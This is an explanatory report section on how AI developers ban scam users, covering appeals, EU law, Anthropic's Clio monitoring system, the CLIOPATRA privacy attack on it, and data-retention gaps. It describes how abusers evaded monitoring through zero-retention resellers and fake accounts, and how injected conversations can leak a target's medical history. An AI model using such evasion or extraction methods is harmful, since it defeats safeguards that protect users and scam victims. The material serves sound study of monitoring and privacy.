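Milder penalties reduce the harm of a mistake. Under its usage policy of November 2026, Anthropic may warn users it suspects of a violation, slow or limit their use, or suspend or terminate their access. A limit of 20 messages a day would hardly affect someone checking one text message, but it would seriously slow a scam worker with dozens of targets and would also slow an honest sales team.

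OpenAI uses warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, and lists fraud among the reasons for closure. For some violations it sends a warning first and closes the account only if the problem continues. Warnings suit honest users who have misunderstood a rule, but they are much less suitable for organised scammers, because a supervisor learns from the warning that the company has noticed the account and the staff have time to save their scripts.

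Both companies involve people in more serious decisions. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 EU report that automated systems send warnings and can close accounts after repeated misuse, but that the violations behind a closure are typically found through human review. In a ban letter published by a user in Georgia, Anthropic wrote that automated systems had detected many signals and that staff had then reviewed them "to confirm the system's findings". A reviewer who already knows the system's result may be inclined to agree with it. Hiding that result until the reviewer has decided would make the two checks more independent.

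Software errors can also lock out many users at once. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that "an issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), an outage log, shows that the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes and that OpenAI restored access and emailed the affected users. OpenAI's status updates did not give the cause or the number of accounts affected.

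### Notice and appeal

Banned users can properly contest a decision only if they know the reason for it. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm with more than 60 Claude accounts. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic cited policy violations without specifying which terms Belo had broken. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that Belo could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, explaining that the ban had been a false positive.

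Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, had complained on X, and Tom's Hardware said it was unclear whether the publicity had prompted the reversal. A less visible customer might have waited longer. Anthropic does not say whether it would count this case in its statistics as one reversal or as more than 60.

An anonymous post from the same month, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, describes a similar ban on an agricultural technology firm with about 70 users. The writer didn't know the reason but wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had caused it. The firm's separate API account kept working, and the firm received a renewal bill for it, but its administrators could no longer view usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. A day and a half after submitting the appeal form, the firm had heard nothing.

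Developers have a good reason to keep notices short, since scammers would learn what to change from a detailed explanation. But developers could name the type of violation without revealing how they detected it. A scammer would learn almost nothing new from "suspected financial fraud", while an honest user could respond with evidence such as a company registration, a research proposal or a chapter of a novel.

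Anthropic requires banned users to log in to open its appeal form, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Individual users banned under the usage policy can still export their data. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its notification email and provides a separate form for people who cannot find it. In its general moderation policy, OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision, although it promises to reverse the action if an appeal succeeds.

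The June incident shows that a failed appeal does not prove a ban was correct. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked why the company was rejecting appeals when a bug had deactivated accounts the week before. A reply confirmed the bug and told affected users to contact support. A reply in another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, acknowledged that one user's appeal might have been processed before the wider fix and recommended an individual review. That reply dates the mass suspension to 5 July, apparently a mistake for 5 June.

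Such complaints show that wrongful bans happen, but not how often. Most readers cannot check whether a complaint is true, and scammers can also write convincing forum posts.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the DSA requires services that store users' content to give specific reasons when they suspend an account because that content is illegal or breaks their terms. The requirement does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, which could include scam messages sent in bulk. A service might therefore also give no reasons to a user it wrongly accused of sending such messages.

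Under Article 20, online platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months and may not decide those complaints using automation alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding.

It is unclear how far these rights protect someone banned from a chatbot. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which a private chat does not do. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some parts of Claude.ai fall under the law. OpenAI includes ChatGPT in its EU reporting, but writes that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions". Someone banned over private translation requests might therefore have no right under the DSA to have a human decide their complaint.

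Regulators will soon be able to ask OpenAI for more information. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT search has about 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. The law firm Pinsent Masons says such services must undergo annual independent audits and may have to disclose data to regulators. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The audits might produce better evidence about mistaken bans. However, the rights in Articles 20 and 21 belong to users of online platforms, so the designation alone does not extend them to ChatGPT users.

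Social media users already take many disputes to outside bodies. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reported that Appeals Centre Europe received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which more than 12,000 were within its scope. Account suspensions and fraud were among the most common subjects. But Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) says that platforms often fail to send the centre the disputed content. The centre then decides for the user by default, without judging whether the suspension was right. In a dispute over an AI account, that content would be the user's conversations, and a developer that withheld them could lose the case and still keep the ban.

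## Anthropic's Clio system and the privacy of monitored conversations

To find a suspicious account, a developer has to search the conversations of many innocent users. A reviewer who later checks whether a ban was fair has to read what the user wrote, and people tell chatbots things they would not tell a stranger. Anthropic built Clio, which it described in December 2024, so that staff could look for patterns without reading the conversations themselves. A model reads them, and for most purposes staff see only descriptions of large groups of conversations, though searching for abuse is an exception.

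### How Clio groups conversations

According to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the system starts with a sample of conversations. A small, cheap model, instructed to leave out private details, answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as what the user asked for. Anthropic calls the answers "facets". If a florist asks Claude to write to a named supplier about a disputed bill of £2,300, the facet might read "the user wants help complaining to a supplier about a bill".

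Another model turns one of the facets, usually the topic, into an embedding. Clio then sorts the embeddings with a standard method called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the software picks *k* starting centres. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round reduces, or at least does not increase, the total

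Σ ‖*eᵢ* − *c*(*i*)‖²

where *eᵢ* is the embedding of conversation *i* and *c*(*i*) is the centre of its group. As an example, suppose that each embedding is a single number, that the four conversations are at 1, 2, 9 and 10, and that the centres start at 1 and 2. The first centre keeps only the conversation at 1, and the second takes the other three, so it moves to their average, 7. The conversation at 2 is now nearer to the first centre and changes groups. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5 and stay there. Unlike the monitor in the hacking experiment, which sorted each request as it arrived, Clio sorts a whole sample afterwards.

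Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads a sample of the facets and writes a title and short description, again without private details. A model then grades each description from 1 (it could identify a person) to 5 (it identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that fail. A grade of 3 passes, although such a description might narrow a search to a few thousand people. Finally, Clio arranges the groups under broader headings and on a map that analysts can explore.

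Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. At that price, a developer can afford to search far more conversations than its staff could read.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84 per cent. The researchers attribute the lower score partly to the test, because Claude tended to avoid writing convincing harmful conversations and some topics overlapped.

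Staff also checked Clio on real data. They judged that it had summarised 96 per cent of 200 conversations accurately, and that about 3 per cent of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there. These results show that Clio sorts conversations by subject well, but they do not measure how many scams it would find. For example, it could correctly group a romance scammer's messages under "write affectionate messages" without identifying the scam.

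To test privacy, the researchers used a model to check 5,000 real conversations for private information at each stage. The model flagged about 10 per cent of the original conversations, about 1.5 per cent of the first summaries and none of the final group descriptions. It had scored 98 per cent on a separate test, but it would miss any leak it could not recognise.

Outside researchers Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later found such leaks. In *CLIOPATRA*, they attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using a mix of artificial medical conversations and real public ones. Their attacker knew a target's age, sex and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. In up to 65 per cent of cases, the attacker learned the target's medical history from Clio's group descriptions, and those answers were almost always right. The automated privacy check failed to catch major leaks.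 The attack succeeded less often as the total number of conversations grew.

The attack became more relevant in 2026, when Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only group descriptions and totals, which Anthropic then published.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports a privacy audit of this release. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The company thinks attacks that add conversations are possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, because an attacker would not know the sampling dates or the researchers'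 questions in advance. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers and their acquaintances might know both, and that malicious users already send Claude huge numbers of messages.

Random sampling gives some protection that an attacker cannot easily overcome. If a study samples one conversation in 400, the target's conversation will usually not be included, however many others the attacker adds. But sampling does little to protect someone whose conversation is included.

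### The version that finds abuse

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off two of the system's four privacy measures, the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this as "a different version of Clio", whose results a small number of authorised staff can link to individual accounts. The change is hard to avoid, because a minimum group size of 50 would hide a scam team with five accounts, and Anthropic has to identify individual accounts to ban them.

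Differential privacy, a mathematical standard that Clio does not meet, makes the conflict precise. A system satisfies it if, for every possible output and every person,

P(output with the person's data) ≤ *e*^ε × P(output without it)

Here *e* is about 2.718 and ε is a small number that the designer chooses. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so the results reveal very little about any one person and could not expose a lone fraudster. The limit is looser for groups, so five accounts could make a result up to 1.6 times as likely, and 50 accounts up to 148 times. A system with this guarantee might reveal a large network but would barely detect a small team.

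Tamkin and colleagues write that such guarantees are difficult to apply to a system that produces written descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues think measures like Clio's are inadequate without them. For published research, Annamalai and colleagues have the better argument, because researchers rarely need to know about only five people. An abuse investigator does, so users need other protections there, such as controls on who can open the results.

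Tamkin and colleagues describe three kinds of coordinated abuse that Clio helped find. In the first, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject, although no single conversation broke the rules. In the second, a set of accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. In the third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude. Authorised staff reviewed each suspicious group and investigated the accounts before banning them. None of these cases was a scam, but the shared role-play prompt is much like the instructions that the dating-app studio gave its personas.

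Clio can greatly reduce the number of conversations people read. Suppose it sorts a million conversations into 5,000 groups. If analysts read every title, choose ten groups and open 20 conversations in each, they read 200 conversations instead of a million. How well this protects privacy depends on which ten groups they choose. Anthropic warns in an appendix that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". Under the instructions for writing them, "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". An analyst who trusts an alarming title may open the conversations of people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not ban anyone automatically based on Clio's groups alone.

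Clio can also help find a classifier's mistakes. Anthropic had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often its existing classifiers had flagged that group. A high rating with few flags suggested missed misuse, while the opposite suggested false positives. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged many requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information. This comparison can find misuse in conversations that no classifier has flagged, but it depends on Claude's ratings being right.

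### Who can read a conversation, and when it leaves the company

As of November 2026, under its *Covered Models* policy, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days by default. It then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Automated systems review the stored data by default. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. According to an advisory from JetStream Security, only approved reviewers can open flagged data, their tools block exports, and Anthropic logs each access in a record that nobody can alter.

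In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was developing features to keep users' data private even from its own employees. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and employees might review "the most critical risks", such as threats to life, plans to harm others or a massive cyberattack. The examples did not include fraud. If OpenAI limited employee review to those examples, its investigators could no longer read prompts like the staff reports that exposed Date Bait. The cases it published in 2026 show that its investigators could still read such prompts.

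Under the Gemini app's privacy notice in 2025, Google could keep conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had read them. It first separated them from the user's account, but kept them even if the user deleted the conversation. Google kept prompts and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days to detect abuse.

Authorities can request conversations, or a developer can volunteer information. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that it handles requests for content, for other account records and for emergency disclosure. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a user to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Most scams would not meet that test, but OpenAI still gave the authorities its findings on the Poipet network, so it evidently decides whether to share the results of an investigation separately from whether to report a user in an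 emergency.

Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", but its September 2026 publication does not define the phrase. In the publication's biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries. It explained that it was not claiming the researchers intended harm, and that naming them could put them at risk. A worker in a scam compound might face similar danger if a report reached the wrong police officer.

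### Zero data retention and the gap it leaves

Some businesses want the developer to keep nothing. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to use Anthropic's strongest models because storing their data would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. The GDPR does not ban 30 days of storage, but a hospital or law firm would have to justify it and would also have duties of confidentiality. Hackers can also steal stored data, and courts can demand it.

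Anthropic argued that it needed the data to recognise misuse spread over many requests, sessions or accounts, and gave fraud as one example. It also said that some attackers had stolen business customers' credentials and that it would struggle to notice such theft without monitoring, so retention can protect customers too.

The biology platform that regained access to Claude within days of its ban is a clear example of the gap. It used a service with zero data retention to hide what its researchers asked. Anthropic began investigating after a classifier blocked a grant application. The platform's developers had used Claude for their own work outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts, and had referred to the researchers as customers. After the bans, the researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

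A scam operation that bought access from such an intermediary could benefit from the same arrangement. Classifiers could still block an openly criminal request as it arrived, but investigators could not search past messages for a phone number that WhatsApp had shared with them.

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer or plan systems meant to preserve some monitoring without the companies holding the data themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Private Safety Processing would look for misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards stores the data in the customer's cloud account.

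| Arrangement | Where prompts and outputs are kept | Who can review them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | With OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Nowhere at OpenAI after processing | Nobody at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's strongest models, default | With Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Automated systems, then authorised staff |
| Anthropic's strongest models, temporary zero data retention | Nowhere at Anthropic after processing | Automated checks as each request arrives |
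| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | The customer |

Willing's headline overstates how much Anthropic changed its policy. In November 2026, 30-day retention was still the default for these models. Eligible customers could have zero data retention for a limited time, mainly for internal applications. That restriction should make it harder for an intermediary to hide strangers' requests this way, although Anthropic also lets certain products built on Claude extend zero retention to their business customers.

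Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that alerts under the new system go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. This works well for a bank dealing with a misbehaving employee or a stolen password. If the customer is a scam operation, the alert warns the scammers. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with temporary zero data retention, so it can act without relying on scammers to report themselves.

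A developer that sees only a safety signal, without the conversation behind it, can also do less in response. The signal might justify restricting an account, but it would not contain the scammer's phone number for WhatsApp to look up. If the user appealed, a reviewer would have little to examine unless the user supplied the conversation.

### Privacy objections and European law

Anthropic consulted privacy and civil-liberties experts while developing Clio. Tamkin and colleagues report that government access to data came up in these discussions. They also acknowledge that users may find such a system invasive, and that someone could use it in ways that interfere with civil liberties.

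Anthropic's monitoring before the 2024 American elections shows why this is a serious concern. The company had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, used Clio to group them, and had staff review the groups. It removed some accounts, mostly for campaign work that its rules prohibited. Many of the other users were asking innocent questions about how the political system works. The same method would let a company, or a government that could compel one, search for people with a particular opinion.

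Anthropic replies that it limits access and retention, collects summaries where it can, and has told the public how the system works. It also points to abuse that nobody could have found by reviewing conversations one at a time. These are good reasons to have a system like this, but they do not show that the limits hold in practice. The outside audit cannot settle that either, because it covered only the data released to researchers. Anthropic's privacy threat model expressly excludes its internal use of the tool. An auditor could check the abuse-finding version by counting how many conversations staff opened and how many led to action, and by verifying that each search had an approved purpose.

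Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal ground for using personal data. Consent would not work for detecting scammers, because they could refuse it. The most likely ground is Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override it. The law's introductory text accepts preventing fraud as a legitimate interest where the processing is strictly necessary. A developer that searches summaries before opening conversations has a stronger case for necessity than one whose staff read conversations freely.

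Article 9 sets a stricter test for information about health, religion, sex life and similar matters, which people often mention to chatbots. The developer needs one of the article's exceptions as well as a legitimate interest. None of the exceptions is specifically for fraud prevention, though a European or national law could permit such use of the information as a matter of substantial public interest.

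The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. For its research releases, Anthropic uses three criteria for anonymity from draft European guidelines: nobody can single out a person's record, link it to other information about them, or infer anything specific about them. Published group descriptions may meet these criteria, but results that staff can trace to an account do not. The GDPR also applies to the processing that produces the descriptions, even if the descriptions are anonymous, because that processing starts with people's conversations.

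### People who never agreed to the terms

A scammer accepts the developer's terms when opening an account, but may then paste in the messages, name, phone number and photographs of a victim who has not accepted those terms. Date Bait's daily reports listed individual victims and how much the staff hoped to take from each. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) describes how the company handles personal data "when you use our website, applications, and services", but a victim may never have used any of them.

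The people on the fake dating apps didn't know they were talking to Claude. When Anthropic's investigators sampled the exchanges, they saw that users had disclosed illness and distress, believing they were writing to a person they hoped to meet.

Other investigations expose bystanders in the same way. The requests that Chinese developers secretly passed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi when they uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers where their requests were going, and did not say whether it had told any of them itself.

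No AI developer appears to have published a procedure for notifying scam victims whose details it finds. Anthropic does not mention contacting any of the 25,000 people who talked to the dating-app personas. Article 14 of the GDPR generally requires a company that obtains a person's data from someone else to inform that person within a month. Exceptions apply where this would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the processing. A developer might fairly rely on them if it has only a first name, or needs to keep its investigation secret for a few days to identify the rest of a network. Relying on them is harder to justify when the developer has a phone number, the investigation has ended and the victim is still paying the scammers.

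A direct warning could still fail. A stranger's message saying that an AI company has found the victim's messages to a scammer would resemble the False Witness operation, which offered to help fraud victims. Victims might ignore the warning, or learn to trust the next stranger who sends one. WhatsApp could instead show the warning inside the chat with the scammer, and the AI developer would need to send WhatsApp only the scammer's number.
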